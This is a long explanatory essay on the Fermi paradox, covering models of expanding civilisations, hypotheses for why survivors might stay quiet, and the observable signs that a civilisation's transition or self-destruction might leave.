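Nobody can measure $f$ directly, but we can infer something about it from our own existence. If a front had passed through the Solar System a billion years ago, its builders would have used the planets before humans could evolve. Species like ours can therefore arise only where no front has yet arrived, and they appear at a rate proportional to $f(t)g(t)$. If expanders were common or very fast, nearly all such species would have appeared earlier than we did.

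In *Estimates for the number of visible galaxy-spanning civilizations*, Olson (2015) turned this into numbers. He supposed that humanity arrived at the average time for such species, or one or two standard deviations late, and adjusted the rate of expanders until the model agreed. With nine speeds and three accounts of how often life arises, he had 81 scenarios. For the account he considers realistic, in which gamma-ray bursts sometimes set life back, the average number of expanding civilisations visible from Earth with unlimited telescopes is:

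| Speed (share of light speed) | Humanity on time | One standard deviation late | Two standard deviations late |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 57 | 520 | 1,800 |
| 30% | 2.1 | 19 | 67 |
| 50% | 0.40 | 3.7 | 13 |
| 70% | 0.11 | 1.0 | 3.5 |
| 90% | 0.02 | 0.19 | 0.68 |

If civilisations expand at 90% of light speed, the expected number visible to us is below one in every scenario, so they could be filling the universe while we see none. They would also be very rare, with typically about one appearing per billion years among perhaps a hundred million large galaxies.

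Olson's results assume that at least about a tenth of galaxy-spanning civilisations go on to other galaxies, and he says the results would need revision if only one in a thousand did. He also acknowledges that a mixture of common slow expanders and rare fast ones could change the results substantially, and that treating humanity as a typical arrival is a contested kind of reasoning. *On the Likelihood of Observing Extragalactic Civilizations* (2020) uses the same kind of model with a rival rule, the self-indication assumption.

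The mathematics looks sound. *The Cosmological Hart-Tipler Conjecture* (2026) derives a closely matching formula for separate galaxies instead of continuous space, with an extra term for a galaxy that produces expanders of its own. But it also assumes that expanders arise at random and spread spherically, so it can't test whether they do.

### Grabby aliens

*If Loud Aliens Explain Human Earliness, Quiet Aliens Are Also Rare* (Hanson, Martin and colleagues, 2021) tries to explain why humans exist so early. It uses a "hard steps" model in which intelligent life requires several very unlikely events in a row. If there are $n$ of them, the chance that a planet completes them all in time $T$ is proportional to $T^n$. With six hard steps, a planet that stays habitable ten times as long is a million times as likely to complete them. Some small stars will last about two thousand times as long as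 the Sun, so if their planets are suitable, almost all intelligent life should appear in the far future.

Their explanation is that civilisations have a deadline for evolving. "Grabby" civilisations expand at a common speed, visibly change the space they control, and die out only if another grabby civilisation displaces them. Once they have filled the universe, there are no empty regions left where a new civilisation could evolve. We are early compared with all the civilisations that might have evolved without this deadline, but not compared with those that could evolve before it.

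The model has three parameters, and Hanson and colleagues fit each to a different observation:

- The number of hard steps comes from Earth's history. If a planet gets through them all, the average length of each hard step, and of the time left over at the end, is the habitable period divided by $n+1$. Earth's period is about 5.4 billion years. Complex life has about 1.1 billion left, which suggests four steps, while life took about 0.4 billion to appear, which suggests twelve. They use six as a middle value for the whole model, with a range of 3 to 12.
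- The birth rate comes from today's date. They assume that humanity might become grabby within about ten million years, and treat the present as a random draw from the dates at which grabby civilisations begin.
- The speed comes from the sky. Slow fronts would give us plenty of notice and look enormous, usually much larger than the full moon. We see none, so they conclude that the fronts move at more than half the speed of light.

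If these figures are right, grabby civilisations already control 40 to 50% of the universe, and our descendants could meet one 200 million to 2 billion years from now. Each civilisation would eventually hold between 100,000 and 30 million galaxies.

The model also limits how many quiet civilisations there can be. Here "quiet" means any civilisation that fails to expand, to last or to change its surroundings visibly, so one that broadcasts loudly from a single planet still counts as quiet. Suppose there are $R$ quiet civilisations for each grabby one. With six hard steps and a quiet life of a million years, $R$ must be over a thousand before we should expect even one to have been active at a place and time that we could see. It must be over ten thousand for our galaxy to have held another one at any time, and over ten million for one to be active there now. (For fronts at half the speed of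 light, the required ratios are four to eight times smaller.)

These are thresholds, and nobody knows the true ratio. One of the team asked his Twitter followers about humanity's chances, and the median answer corresponded to an $R$ of about 2.5. If that were typical, the expected number of other civilisations in the Milky Way's whole past would be about 0.00025. If civilisations last only 150 years, as Garrett suggests, one would be active now only if there were about 70 billion quiet civilisations for each grabby one. That would be a very severe late filter, but the ratio wouldn't show whether civilisations died in the phase, chose to stay at home or found interstellar travel impossible.

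How early humans are depends heavily on whether planets around small stars can produce intelligence. Olson assumed that planets have only 6 billion years to do so and found that, without any expanders, the average arrival date would be 14.9 billion years after the Big Bang, which makes our arrival at 13.8 billion years unsurprising. Hanson and colleagues reply that ruling out small stars means assuming that intelligence can arise only on planets much like ours, when it might also arise on ocean worlds, for example. They find that if intelligence requires six hard steps, humans would still be in about the earliest 10% even if no planet stays habitable for more than 10 billion years. Being in the earliest 10% is much weaker evidence for a universe full of aliens than being in the earliest 1% would be.

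The empty sky can't confirm the model, because the model's estimate of expansion speed already relies on it. *Autonomous AI-Cosmoindustry and the Quiet Expansion Filter* (2026) raises a different objection, arguing that automated industry might spread with only weak signatures, which would make the lack of a visible frontier weaker evidence that none exists. Hanson and colleagues allow for this. Most of their model still holds if we would at least notice being inside an expanding civilisation's region, but the empty sky no longer sets a minimum speed. Fronts could then be slower, and astronomers might find their edges as long, faint circular arcs.

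### Slow and patchy settlement

Expansion may also stall. Landis (1998), in *The Fermi Paradox*, applied percolation theory, the mathematics of how a liquid seeps through porous rock. In his model, ships have a maximum range and some settlements permanently stop sending them out. If star systems lie on a cubic grid, each with six neighbours in range, every chain of settlements eventually ends when the probability that a settlement founds others is below about 31%. Just above that threshold, some chains continue without limit but leave large gaps, and Earth could lie in one of them.

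This explanation is attractive because it works if enough settlements lose interest in travel, even if others don't. But the threshold for $p$ falls as more neighbours come within range. A civilisation with better ships can therefore keep spreading with a lower $p$, so the explanation still requires nearly every civilisation to have poor ships or little persistence.

Stars also move, which the grid leaves out. As Carroll-Nellenback, Frank and colleagues (2019), in *The Fermi Paradox and the Aurora Effect*, point out, a model with fixed stars can't show that settlement stalls for long, because stars carry their settlements to new neighbours. The average wait for a suitable system to drift into range is

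$$T_c = \frac{1}{f\rho\, v_s\,\pi d_p^2}$$

where $\rho$ is the density of stars, $f$ the share that settlers can use, $v_s$ the typical speed of the stars and $d_p$ the range of the ships. For stars near the Sun, ships that can travel ten light-years, and one usable system in ten, the wait is about 140,000 years. At 30 kilometres per second, a star could itself cover a distance equal to the width of the Galaxy in about a billion years.

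Settlement goes much faster where usable systems are plentiful. If each hop covers ten light-years at 1% of light speed and the settlers then need a century to build the next ship, the front moves at about 0.9% of light speed and crosses the Galaxy in 11 million years. A pause of 10,000 years after every hop would stretch this to about 110 million years, still about 1% of the Galaxy's age.

Carroll-Nellenback and colleagues therefore conclude that the Milky Way fills up readily but needn't stay full. If settlements die out, the Galaxy can reach a balance in which some usable systems are always empty. Chance concentrations of good planets can also support long-lived clusters of settlements, with large empty regions between them. Earth could be in an empty region, or someone could have settled it so long ago that geology has erased the traces.

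In a simple model of this balance, each settlement lasts $L$ years and sends a ship to a random usable system once every $\tau$ years. The share of usable systems that are settled then holds steady at $1-\tau/L$. If $\tau$ is 10,000 years and $L$ is 12,500, a fifth of the systems are occupied at any time, but settlers typically reach an empty one within only about 50,000 years. For Earth's typical wait to be ten million years at the same level of settlement, each colony would have to last 2.5 million years and send a ship only once every two million. Long waits are easier to explain if settlements are clustered, provided the motions of the stars don't shorten them.

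Patchy settlement can explain why nobody is here, the question Carroll-Nellenback and colleagues set out to answer, but not why we see nobody elsewhere. Slow expansion makes that harder to explain, because we would have longer to see a civilisation before it reached us. A front that started 50,000 light-years away and moved at 1% of light speed would take five million years to arrive, but we could see any Dyson swarms built around its first stars at the outset after only 50,000 years.

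## Could a civilisation survive and stay unseen?

If survivors of the phase usually live quietly, that would explain both why nobody has reached Earth and why astronomers see no swarms around other stars. Centauri Dreams (2008), a blog about interstellar flight, traced the puzzle to the assumption that advanced civilisations must colonise the Galaxy, and warned that people tend to attribute human motives to aliens. It is harder to find a motive that nearly every civilisation would share than to imagine other motives.

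### Turning inward

In 2012 the futurist John Smart proposed the transcension hypothesis, which holds that advanced civilisations move towards what he called inner space. He saw a trend from stars and planets to brains and computer chips, in which the most complex activity takes place in ever smaller, denser and faster systems. He expected the trend to end in something like a black hole, which packs matter about as tightly as physics allows.

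Speed is one reason a civilisation might prefer small computers. Light crosses the width of the Earth in 43 thousandths of a second and a centimetre in 33 trillionths, so the parts of a centimetre-wide computer can exchange signals about a billion times as often as the parts of a planet-sized one. A mind that ran a million times faster than a human one would experience the eight-and-a-half-year wait for a reply from the nearest star as eight and a half million years. Contact might also be worth little, because according to *Exponential Solitude*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, a civilisation that keeps accelerating matches a neighbour's level for only an instant, after which the two are as unequal as humans and oysters.

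*Fermi's Paradox* (Ćirković, 2009) describes a broader version, the transcendence hypothesis, in which civilisations neither die nor spread but turn into something that nobody would recognise as a civilisation. Ćirković traces it to the Russian space pioneer Konstantin Tsiolkovsky, who thought that older civilisations had evolved into a "superreason" with almost godlike powers. He lists the idea among the catastrophes because the change would be sudden and might look like a disaster from outside. If all of a planet's transmitters stopped within a few years, its inhabitants may have died out or may only have stopped using radio.

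Smart predicted that radio leakage from young civilisations would stop, without exception, as each went through its intelligence explosion. He also predicted that planets with signs of life would be scarcer in the inner part of the Galaxy's habitable region, where civilisations have had longer to transcend. Neither prediction will be easy to test. Nobody has yet detected radio leakage from another planet, and if someone did and it then stopped, the civilisation's collapse would explain that equally well.

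A civilisation that becomes more compact but uses the same power still gives off the same amount of waste heat. To stay unseen, it must use very little power or put its heat somewhere out of sight. A black hole would work, because one with the mass of the Sun has a temperature of about 60 billionths of a kelvin and radiates almost nothing back.

Smart's claim also requires every mature civilisation to go and leave nothing running. He compared those that stay outside to failures in embryonic development, which are rare. But an embryo follows genetic instructions that natural selection has tested over many generations. Nobody has found anything that could do the same for civilisations, which arise separately and may each go through the phase only once.

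### Waiting for the cold

Anders Sandberg and Stuart Armstrong, who worked out how to take Mercury apart, joined Ćirković in 2017 to propose that civilisations might be asleep. They called this the aestivation hypothesis, after the animals that sleep through a hot summer. It rests on Landauer's principle, which says that erasing one bit of information gives off at least this much heat:

$$E = kT\ln 2$$

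Here $k$ is Boltzmann's constant and $T$ is the temperature of whatever receives the heat. Ordinary computers erase bits whenever they overwrite memory, and even a very advanced computer would have to erase some to correct errors. The sky's background temperature is 2.7 kelvins today, so a joule of energy is enough to erase at most about $4\times10^{22}$ bits.

The sky is getting colder as the universe expands. In the long run its temperature will halve about every 12 billion years, until it levels off near $3\times10^{-30}$ kelvins. A joule could then erase roughly $10^{30}$ times as many bits as it can now. A civilisation that wanted to compute as much as possible, and didn't mind waiting, should therefore gather its fuel, stay dormant for more than a trillion years, and then start computing.

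Dormant civilisations would still want to claim a region early, keep latecomers out and stop useful matter from drifting beyond their reach. Gas that stayed in a galaxy when, by known physics, it should escape would therefore count in favour of the hypothesis, and the ordinary gas losses that astronomers observe count somewhat against it. Burning stars are weaker evidence against it than they seem, because turning hydrogen into helium releases only 0.7% of its mass as energy. A civilisation that could later convert the rest into energy would lose little by leaving the stars alight.

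Charles Bennett, a founder of the physics of computation, replied in 2019 with Robin Hanson and Jess Riedel. They pointed out that the argument assumes the computer must dump its entropy, or disorder, into the background sky. Erasing a bit moves one bit of disorder out of the memory, but that disorder can go into any system that isn't already as disordered as possible.

For example, if gas confined to one half of a container expands slowly to fill the whole container, it can take up one bit of disorder for each molecule, so a gram of hydrogen has room for about $3\times10^{23}$ erasures. This number doesn't depend on temperature, because in colder surroundings each erasure gives off less heat and the expanding gas absorbs less. It will therefore be the same in a trillion years as it is today. The present universe is full of matter that is far from maximum disorder, so Bennett, Hanson and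 Riedel concluded that aliens need not wait to be active.

Their reply doesn't rule out waiting, but it removes the reason that was supposed to apply to every civilisation. A civilisation could save its fuel for the cold era and meanwhile live on starlight that would otherwise be lost in space, but its swarm of collectors would be visible. If it wanted somewhere cold to put its waste heat, it could already use a black hole, since one with the Sun's mass is more than 40 million times colder than the sky.

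Sleeping is also risky. In the long run, the sky will cool by about one part in 17 billion a year. By the same reasoning as Binder's rule for delaying a dangerous step, another year of sleep is worthwhile only if the chance of being destroyed during it is less than about one in 17 billion.

### Growing too slowly to notice

In Haqq-Misra and Baum's sustainability solution, fast-growing civilisations collapse and only slow-growing ones last. Wong and Bartlett later described how a society might turn from growth to stability, but under the sustainability solution only slow-growing civilisations would remain even if none had planned to grow slowly.

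Moving into space would not save a civilisation that kept growing exponentially. Suppose it spreads in every direction at the speed of light, the limit for any ship, through space with evenly distributed resources. After $t$ years it controls a volume proportional to $t^3$, which grows at a rate of $3/t$ a year, or 1% after 300 years. An economy that keeps growing by more than 1% a year will eventually need more resources than the civilisation controls.

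So Haqq-Misra and Baum are right that fast growth has to end. But slow growth fills a galaxy too. To get from one settled system to a hundred billion, a civilisation has to grow by a factor of $10^{11}$, which takes

$$t = \frac{\ln 10^{11}}{r} \approx \frac{25}{r}$$

years at a yearly growth rate $r$. At 0.001% a year, far too slow for anyone to notice in a lifetime, that is 2.5 million years. At a hundredth of that rate it is 250 million. A civilisation that started a billion years ago and still has fewer than ten systems must have grown by less than about two billionths a year on average. Survivors therefore have to stop growing almost completely, and the need to avoid collapse doesn't force them to go that far.

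If this proposal is right, radio astronomers have a better chance of detecting a civilisation than under most other proposals. A steady society could run a transmitter for a million years if it wanted to, and its modest industry might be detectable from a nearby star. The ruins of fast-growing societies might also be visible, especially if some built on a large scale before they collapsed.

Ćirković discusses an idea from Karl Schroeder's novel *Permanence* that takes restraint much further. Intelligence and toolmaking might be temporary adaptations that are lost as conditions change. The species would live on, but natural selection would gradually replace its tools with bodily abilities, leaving no civilisation to detect. Ćirković objects that whatever its ancestors built in space should still be there, and that a complex society needn't keep evolving by the same rules as wild animals.

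### Machines that don't want an empire

The astrophysicists Rees and Livio suggest that the survivors may be machines. In Scientific American's *Most Aliens May Be Artificial Intelligence, Not Life as We Know It*, they argue that chemistry limits how powerful a living brain can become, a limit that doesn't apply to computers. On Earth, machines might overtake people within a century or two and then last for billions of years. If other planets have a similar history, nearly all the intelligence in the Galaxy should be artificial.

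They don't think this makes the silence much stranger. Natural selection favoured competition among living things, but machines that other machines design needn't be aggressive or expansionist, and might lead "quiet, contemplative lives". That is true, but it explains the silence only if almost none of them are expansionist, which the argument doesn't show. Even a machine that only wanted to contemplate could contemplate more with more energy and matter. Natural selection could also return, because it acts on anything that copies itself with differences that later copies inherit, including machines.

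Rees and Livio expect machine intelligence to live in deep space, away from its makers' planet, and they suggest looking for Dyson spheres and for artefacts in the Solar System. They think any signal would more likely be a by-product or malfunction of some enormously complicated machine than a message. *Post-singular Evolution and Post-singular Civilizations* concludes almost the opposite, that survivors may be strongly inclined to communicate and could join a "galactic cultural field". Both predictions start with civilisations that have survived a singularity, so survival alone evidently tells us little about how much they would communicate.

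In the Russian newspaper *Troitsky Variant* in May 2026, the astrophysicist Sergey Popov gave a more specific reason for machines to stay at home. He argued that as a civilisation becomes too complicated for its members to steer, it hands more of its large decisions to AI. A rational AI would then drop projects that appeal mainly for their prestige or romance, and Popov thinks galactic expansion may be one of them. Universe Today adds conquest to the motives such an AI would reject.

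### The case for a ten-kilogram backup

Sergey Ivliev, an independent researcher in Vienna, accepts that this is true of empires but not of backups. In the preprint *Autonomous AI-Cosmoindustry and the Quiet Expansion Filter*, he argues that a civilisation around a single star can lose everything in one disaster. It could protect itself by sending out small machines with archives, genomes and the means to build more equipment. This becomes possible once it has industry in space that can run, repair and extend itself with little help from living beings. He guesses that humanity is 50 to 200 years from having such industry.

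The energy cost is very low. For a probe of 10 kilograms at 1% of the speed of light,

$$E = \tfrac{1}{2}mv^2 = \tfrac{1}{2}\times 10 \times (3\times10^6)^2 = 4.5\times10^{13}\ \text{joules}$$

That is 12.5 gigawatt-hours, or about two seconds of humanity's present energy use. A square kilometre of solar collectors at the Earth's distance from the Sun would take about nine hours to supply it, even if the collectors and the launcher wasted nothing. Ivliev's estimate is a few hours.

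His figure also leaves out the energy needed to stop the probe. A rocket with an exhaust speed of 1,000 kilometres per second would need a launch mass about 20 times the probe's own to bring it to rest. The same collectors would then have to work for about eight days, which is still a short time.

Ivliev imagines one launch a year for ten thousand years, enough to send a probe to each of the roughly ten thousand star systems within a hundred light-years. Without the fuel for stopping, the programme would use 1.4 megawatts on average, which one large wind turbine could supply. If each successful probe built two or three others from local materials, there would be between a million and a billion probes within a few million years.

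He puts the decision as a simple rule. A backup is worthwhile if

$$pV > c$$

where $p$ is the chance per billion years of a catastrophe that would end a civilisation without backups, $V$ is the value it places on its own survival, and $c$ is the cost as a share of its energy budget. (For the comparison to make sense, $V$ has to be on the same scale as $c$.) Even for humanity at its present energy use, $c$ would be less than one part in ten million, so $p$ and $V$ can be small.

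Energy is not the only cost, however. A machine that can rebuild a civilisation can also build a hostile one, and its goals may change during thousands of years out of reach. Carl Sagan and William Newman warned in 1983 that unrestrained self-copying probes could become an infection of the Galaxy. If $q$ is the chance that a backup works when needed and $r$ is the chance, over the same billion years, that it destroys the civilisation that sent it, the rule becomes

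$$(pq - r)V > c$$

When $r$ is larger than $pq$, a cautious civilisation sends out no probes, even if launching them takes no resources. Ivliev expects strict limits on copying, with regular checks and a way to shut each probe down. These might make $r$ very small, but a probe four light-years away can't be supervised closely.

Ivliev thinks such an expansion would be hard to see, because the probes would be small, use little power and lie dormant for long periods. But he also argues that advanced civilisations would not all stay at home, because their values would differ, and the same reasoning makes it unlikely that they would all stay quiet. Out of a billion probes, a few might well build something enormous. This only partly weakens his theory, because he uses quietness just to explain how an exception could have gone unnoticed. His main explanation for the silence is that no civilisation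 within reach of us ever developed self-sustaining industry in space.

Searching the Moon, asteroids and stable orbits for small, dead objects would test this better than searching for megastructures. Ivliev also suggests looking for unusual combinations of features on nearby planets and for short, directed signals that don't repeat. The radio astronomer Ronald Bracewell proposed interstellar messenger probes in 1960, and Centauri Dreams' *Interstellar Probes Moving Beyond Bracewell* (2026) notes that much of the Solar System has yet to be searched for them.

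### Would everyone stay quiet?

All these proposals treat a civilisation as if it made one decision and kept to it. Robin Hanson objects that its members will differ, and that competition favours those who expand and use more resources.

Suppose that 999,999 people in every million stay at home and keep their numbers steady, while the descendants of the remaining one increase in number by 0.01% a year. After about 140,000 years the expanders are as numerous as everybody else, and after 280,000 they outnumber the rest by a million to one. This doesn't require anyone to change their mind. The original majority may still be content, but it no longer has much influence on what the civilisation looks like from outside.

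The calculation assumes that the desire to expand passes from parents to children, or from one machine to its copies. If the children of settlers were no keener to travel than anyone else, selection would have little effect. The calculation also assumes that the majority lets the expanders leave.

A lasting authority could stop a civilisation from expanding. Ćirković considers civilisations that slip into permanent totalitarianism, perhaps to avoid destroying themselves, and lose interest in the outside universe. If a thousand civilisations each have to prevent a breakout for a billion years, each one's yearly chance of failure must be below one in a trillion for us to expect fewer than one escape. No human government has come near that reliability, though an AI that could copy its goals exactly and check the copies for errors might do much better. Ćirković also notes that some totalitarian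 states might expand aggressively. Fear of rivals around other stars would give them a reason to do so.

He also objects in general to explanations of this kind because he prefers ones that need only a few causes. A thousand separate governments are a thousand causes that all happen to have the same effect. A law of physics would be a single cause. If it made one way of life far better than any other for every advanced mind, civilisations with nothing else in common might all end up living that way.

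Smart's dense inner space would be one such optimum, and extreme cold might be another. Centauri Dreams' *Computation Between the Stars* (2018) describes the physicist Frank Wilczek's idea of "quintelligence", a kind of mind that might grow out of artificial intelligence, and Paul Davies's speculation that such minds would live in interstellar space to exploit the cold. But there is cold space between all the stars, so the cold gives them no reason to stay in one place. An efficient mind could also still want more matter and energy, so an optimum prevents expansion only if extra resources become useless beyond some point, or if fetching them does more harm than good. Ćirković says it is still impossible to tell how closely different civilisations would follow the same path, because nobody knows what the singularity would involve.

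A single early civilisation could also silence all the others by force. In the "deadly probes" hypothesis, it releases self-copying weapons, deliberately or through a fault, that track radio transmissions and destroy their senders. Survivors would have good reason to hide. The astronomer David Brin, in a 1983 review, counted this as one of only two explanations that fit the observations without needing many separate causes. Humans have been broadcasting for only about a century, so our survival rules out little more than attackers within about fifty light-years. The hypothesis requires that the weapons spread throughout the Galaxy without leaving any visible trace and kept working for as long as there were civilisations to silence.

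Ćirković suggests that several explanations might operate together, so no single one has to account for why we see nobody. If 99% of civilisations turn inward, 99% of the rest stop growing, and 99% of those that remain send out nothing larger than Ivliev's probes, then only one in a million does anything visible. If there have been a million civilisations, we would have a 37% chance of seeing none of them.

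Multiplying the shares assumes that the three choices are independent, which they probably aren't. A civilisation that cares enough about growth to resist turning inward is less likely to accept a steady economy or settle for small probes. If only half of those that resisted turning inward stopped growing, and only half of the remainder kept to small probes, one civilisation in 400 would do something visible, or 2,500 out of a million.

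## What would the transition itself look like from far away?

A civilisation that ends up quiet may still have been conspicuous while it was changing. Outsiders might notice it building a swarm, fighting a nuclear war or filling its air with new chemicals, if only for a few years. These are signs of the transition itself, whereas a finished swarm, a ring of wreckage or a beacon that runs for a million years would be a sign of its aftermath.

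### Brief signs and lasting ones

The short form of the Drake equation, rate times duration, works for signs as well as for civilisations. Take 0.01 new civilisations a year in the Galaxy, the rate behind Garrett's estimate of $N$. If each shows a sign for 30 years during its transition, the number visible at any moment is

$$0.01 \times 30 = 0.3$$

Someone who could inspect every star in the Galaxy today would have a 74% chance of seeing none. But if each civilisation leaves a sign that lasts a billion years, and they have been appearing at this rate for at least that long, the number is

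$$0.01 \times 10^9 = 10^7$$

or one for every 25,000 stars.

A perfect survey of a million random stars should then find about 40 of the lasting signs. If it found none, we could conclude with 95% confidence that no more than about 7.5% of civilisations leave them. The same survey would have about one chance in a million of catching a 30-year sign, even if every civilisation produced one. Even if each civilisation collapsed and recovered ten times and showed the sign every time, only three would be visible in the whole Galaxy at any one time. The silence is therefore strong evidence about how common lasting visible results are, but weak evidence about brief phases.

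All this assumes that civilisations arise at a steady rate. Balbi (2017) points out in *The Impact of the Temporal Distribution of Communicating Civilizations on their Detectability* that the Drake equation is a case of Little's law, which also gives the average number of customers in a shop from how often they arrive and how long they stay. He imagined a million civilisations arising within 1,000 light-years of us over the Galaxy's history. For one to be detectable now, they would have to last about 10,000 years on average if the rate were steady, but the figure ranged from 1,000 to 100 million years with other distributions of birth dates.

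The phase may also shorten the time for which outsiders can detect a civilisation at all. Garrett (2026), in *SETI's blind spot*, supposes that technology grows exponentially at a rate $\alpha$ and that our instruments can detect it only between a lower level $K_{\min}$ and an upper level $K_{\max}$. The detectable period is then

$$\tau_d = \frac{1}{\alpha}\ln\left(\frac{K_{\max}}{K_{\min}}\right)$$

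If the upper level is a million times the lower, the transition takes about 20 doublings. That is 2,000 years if technology doubles every century, 100 years if it doubles every five years, and less than 20 years if it doubles in under a year. If one civilisation is born every century, the average number detectable at any time is 20 in the first case, one in the second, and less than 0.2 in the third.

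The upper limit makes sense for radio leakage, which a civilisation may stop producing once it has something better, but less sense for waste heat, which any technology has to give off. Garrett lists megastructures and automatic beacons among the exceptions and recommends looking for them. *Blink and you'll miss it* (2025), which makes the same argument about acceleration, gives megastructures a likely lifetime of millions of years.

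### A star that fades while its swarm grows

As a Dyson swarm grows, which takes only a few years on Armstrong and Sandberg's schedule, its star fades in visible light and brightens in the infrared. The infrared change would be detectable first. When a swarm catches 1% of the light from a star like the Sun, the star fades by only 1%, which is easy to mistake for ordinary variation. But if the swarm is at the Earth's distance and at 394 K, the temperature of a complete shell there, Planck's law implies that it is about three and a half times as bright as the star at a wavelength of 10 micrometres, where the star is dim and the swarm is close to its brightest.

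A swarm's effect on a star's visible light depends on the size of its collectors. According to *The Ĝ Search for Extraterrestrial Civilizations with Large Energy Supplies. IV* (2015), many small collectors would act like a translucent screen, while larger ones could cause irregular dips in brightness of almost any depth and length. A complete swarm would make the star go dark, which is one reason *The Vanishing & Appearing Sources during a Century of Observations project* (2019) looks for stars that have disappeared. Before the swarm was complete, the star would already look too faint for its type. *SETI with Gaia* (2018) proposes comparing the distance estimated from a star's brightness with the distance measured from its parallax, its apparent shift as the Earth moves round the Sun. If a swarm hid 90% of the light, the distance estimated from brightness would be about 3.2 times too large.

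Construction might also be visible before much of a swarm existed. *The Ĝ Infrared Search for Extraterrestrial Civilizations with Large Energy Supplies. I* (2014) mentions work on asteroid mining, which could leave unusual chemical abundances in a star's debris disc, or warm clouds of waste dust.

Astronomers have already seen stars fade and brighten in this way, and have a natural explanation. *Gaia-GIC-1* (Tzanidakis and Davenport, 2026) describes a star about 11,600 light-years away that began to fade rapidly in 2019 and has been bright in the infrared for more than four years. Three earlier dips in its light fit a clump orbiting the star at 1.1 times the Earth's distance from the Sun. Tzanidakis and Davenport think two planetary bodies collided and left a cloud of dust at about 900 K, with roughly a thousandth of the mass of Mercury. The infrared brightness soon levelled off, whereas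 a growing swarm should keep brightening, but this doesn't rule out a swarm because a builder could stop early.

A better test is to compare the starlight blocked with the heat emitted. If a swarm surrounds its star evenly, the two must match. Another star, ASASSN-21qj, fails this test. *A planetary collision afterglow and transit of the resultant debris cloud* (2023) reports that its infrared glow had only 4% of the star's power, and that a deep eclipse began two and a half years after the glow did. Debris from a collision explains both facts. It heated up at once but took time to drift across our line of sight, where it blocked much of the light coming towards us while catching little of the light going elsewhere. A flat or lopsided swarm could also fail the test, so it is better at confirming an even swarm than at ruling out an uneven one.

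Swarms under construction should also be much rarer than finished ones. If a swarm takes 30 years to build and lasts a billion years, there should be about 33 million finished swarms for every one in progress. If a thorough search found no finished swarms, we would therefore be unlikely to find one under construction, unless swarms soon fall apart or the first builders have only just started.

### Traces of self-destruction

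A planet's atmosphere can change much faster than its star. Astronomers can study the atmosphere through transit spectroscopy, which uses the starlight that passes through it when the planet crosses in front of its star. Each gas absorbs particular wavelengths of that light. An atmosphere that was clear in one decade and full of dust or industrial gas in the next would be a candidate sign of the transition.

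Stevens, Forgan and O'Malley James (2015), in *Observational Signatures of Self-Destructive Civilisations*, used the Earth as a model to ask what several kinds of self-inflicted ruin would leave behind:

| Cause | What might be visible | How long it lasts | What observers need |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear war | Gamma-ray flash, glowing air, damaged ozone layer, dust | Milliseconds for the flash, up to about 5 years for the rest | Gamma-ray detectors and transit spectroscopy |
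| Engineered plague | Methane and ethane from decaying bodies | 1 to 30 years | Transit spectroscopy, especially in the infrared |
| Runaway nanomachines ("grey goo") | Dusty air, and artificial deserts that brighten when fully lit | Over 1,000 years | Transit spectroscopy and precise brightness measurements |
| Industrial pollution | Chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) | 10 to 100,000 years | Infrared transit spectroscopy |
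| Colliding satellites | A ring of debris round the planet | Up to 100,000 years | More precise transit measurements than those of 2015 |
| Nuclear waste dumped in the star | Unusual elements, such as extra praseodymium | Thousands of years or more, depending on how the star mixes | Detailed spectra of the star |
| Destruction of the planet | A burst of radiation, then a disc of debris | Days for the burst, centuries or longer for the disc | Infrared images of the disc |

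How long a plague would stay detectable depends on what it kills. If it killed only people, the gases from their bodies would fade within about a year. If it killed every animal, the bodies would release sulphur gases for about 30 years. The signal from grey goo would last longer, because rain and rivers would take thousands of years to wash that much artificial sand into the sea.

The glow after a nuclear war is probably weaker than Stevens and colleagues suggest. They spread an arsenal of 6 million kilotons over 150 million square kilometres of land and get one 25-kiloton bomb per square kilometre. But the division gives 0.04 kilotons per square kilometre, about 600 times less.

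Few of these traces would prove that a civilisation had died. An asteroid impact can also fill the air with dust, and a natural collision can leave a ring. Stevens and colleagues say that confirming a nuclear war would take several independent signs in quick succession. By their account, a living civilisation could produce every sign in the table except grey goo. CFCs are the most informative because different kinds break down at different rates. If the long-lived ones remain but the short-lived ones are gone, production has stopped. Their makers may have died, cleaned up their industry, or gone through a singularity and stopped needing such chemicals.

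Telescopes can also study only a tiny sample of planets. Stevens and colleagues expected the James Webb Space Telescope to study Earth-like planets mainly around small stars within about 33 light-years, and they cite work suggesting that it could detect CFCs at ten times the Earth's level. Only a few hundred stars are that close. If one civilisation per century started polluting its air, and each continued for 100,000 years, the Galaxy would contain a thousand such planets at a time, but the chance that any of those few hundred stars had one would be about one in a million.

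### The energy of a nuclear war

At the beginning of 2026, nine countries had 9,745 warheads available for use. Nuclear Weapons Ban Monitor's *World Divided over Nuclear Weapons as Arsenals Grow* (2026) puts their combined yield at more than 135,000 Hiroshima bombs. Our World in Data's *Estimated explosive power of nuclear weapons deliverable in first strike* (2026) gives the Hiroshima bomb as 0.015 megatons, and a megaton is $4.184\times10^{15}$ joules. The total is

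$$135{,}000 \times 0.015 \times 4.184\times10^{15} \approx 8.5\times10^{18}\ \text{joules}$$

The Sun gives off $3.83\times10^{26}$ joules every second, so it matches the whole arsenal in

$$\frac{8.5\times10^{18}}{3.83\times10^{26}} \approx 2.2\times10^{-8}\ \text{seconds}$$

or 22 billionths of a second. Kristensen, Korda and colleagues (2025), in *Status of World Nuclear Forces*, count about 12,187 warheads when they include those not available for use. If the extra ones have the same average yield, the Sun needs 28 billionths of a second.

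Stevens and colleagues considered the gamma-ray flash from a nuclear war because the Sun is much fainter in gamma rays. They found that setting off the world's weapons would look as bright as a fairly near gamma-ray burst (such as the explosion of a massive star in another galaxy) from no farther away than about eight times the distance between the Earth and the Sun. The war would have to release at least a billion times as much energy to be detectable outside the Solar System.

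### Kipping's loud and dying civilisations

The astronomer David Kipping nevertheless thinks that the first thing we detect may be a disaster of some kind. *The Eschatian Hypothesis* (Kipping, 2025), named from the Greek for "last", proposes that our first confirmed detection will probably be an unusually loud civilisation, quite possibly one in a brief, unstable or final phase. "Loud" here means only bright in whatever astronomers are measuring, whether or not the civilisation expands and lasts as in Hanson's model.

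The argument starts from past astronomical discoveries. The first confirmed planets outside the Solar System orbit a pulsar, the dense remnant of an exploded star, but only eight of the 6,052 planets known by December 2025 orbit pulsars. Giants make up about a third of the stars visible to the naked eye but fewer than one in a hundred of all stars. A galaxy like ours has only about two supernovae a century, but astronomers find thousands every year because supernovae are visible from so far away.

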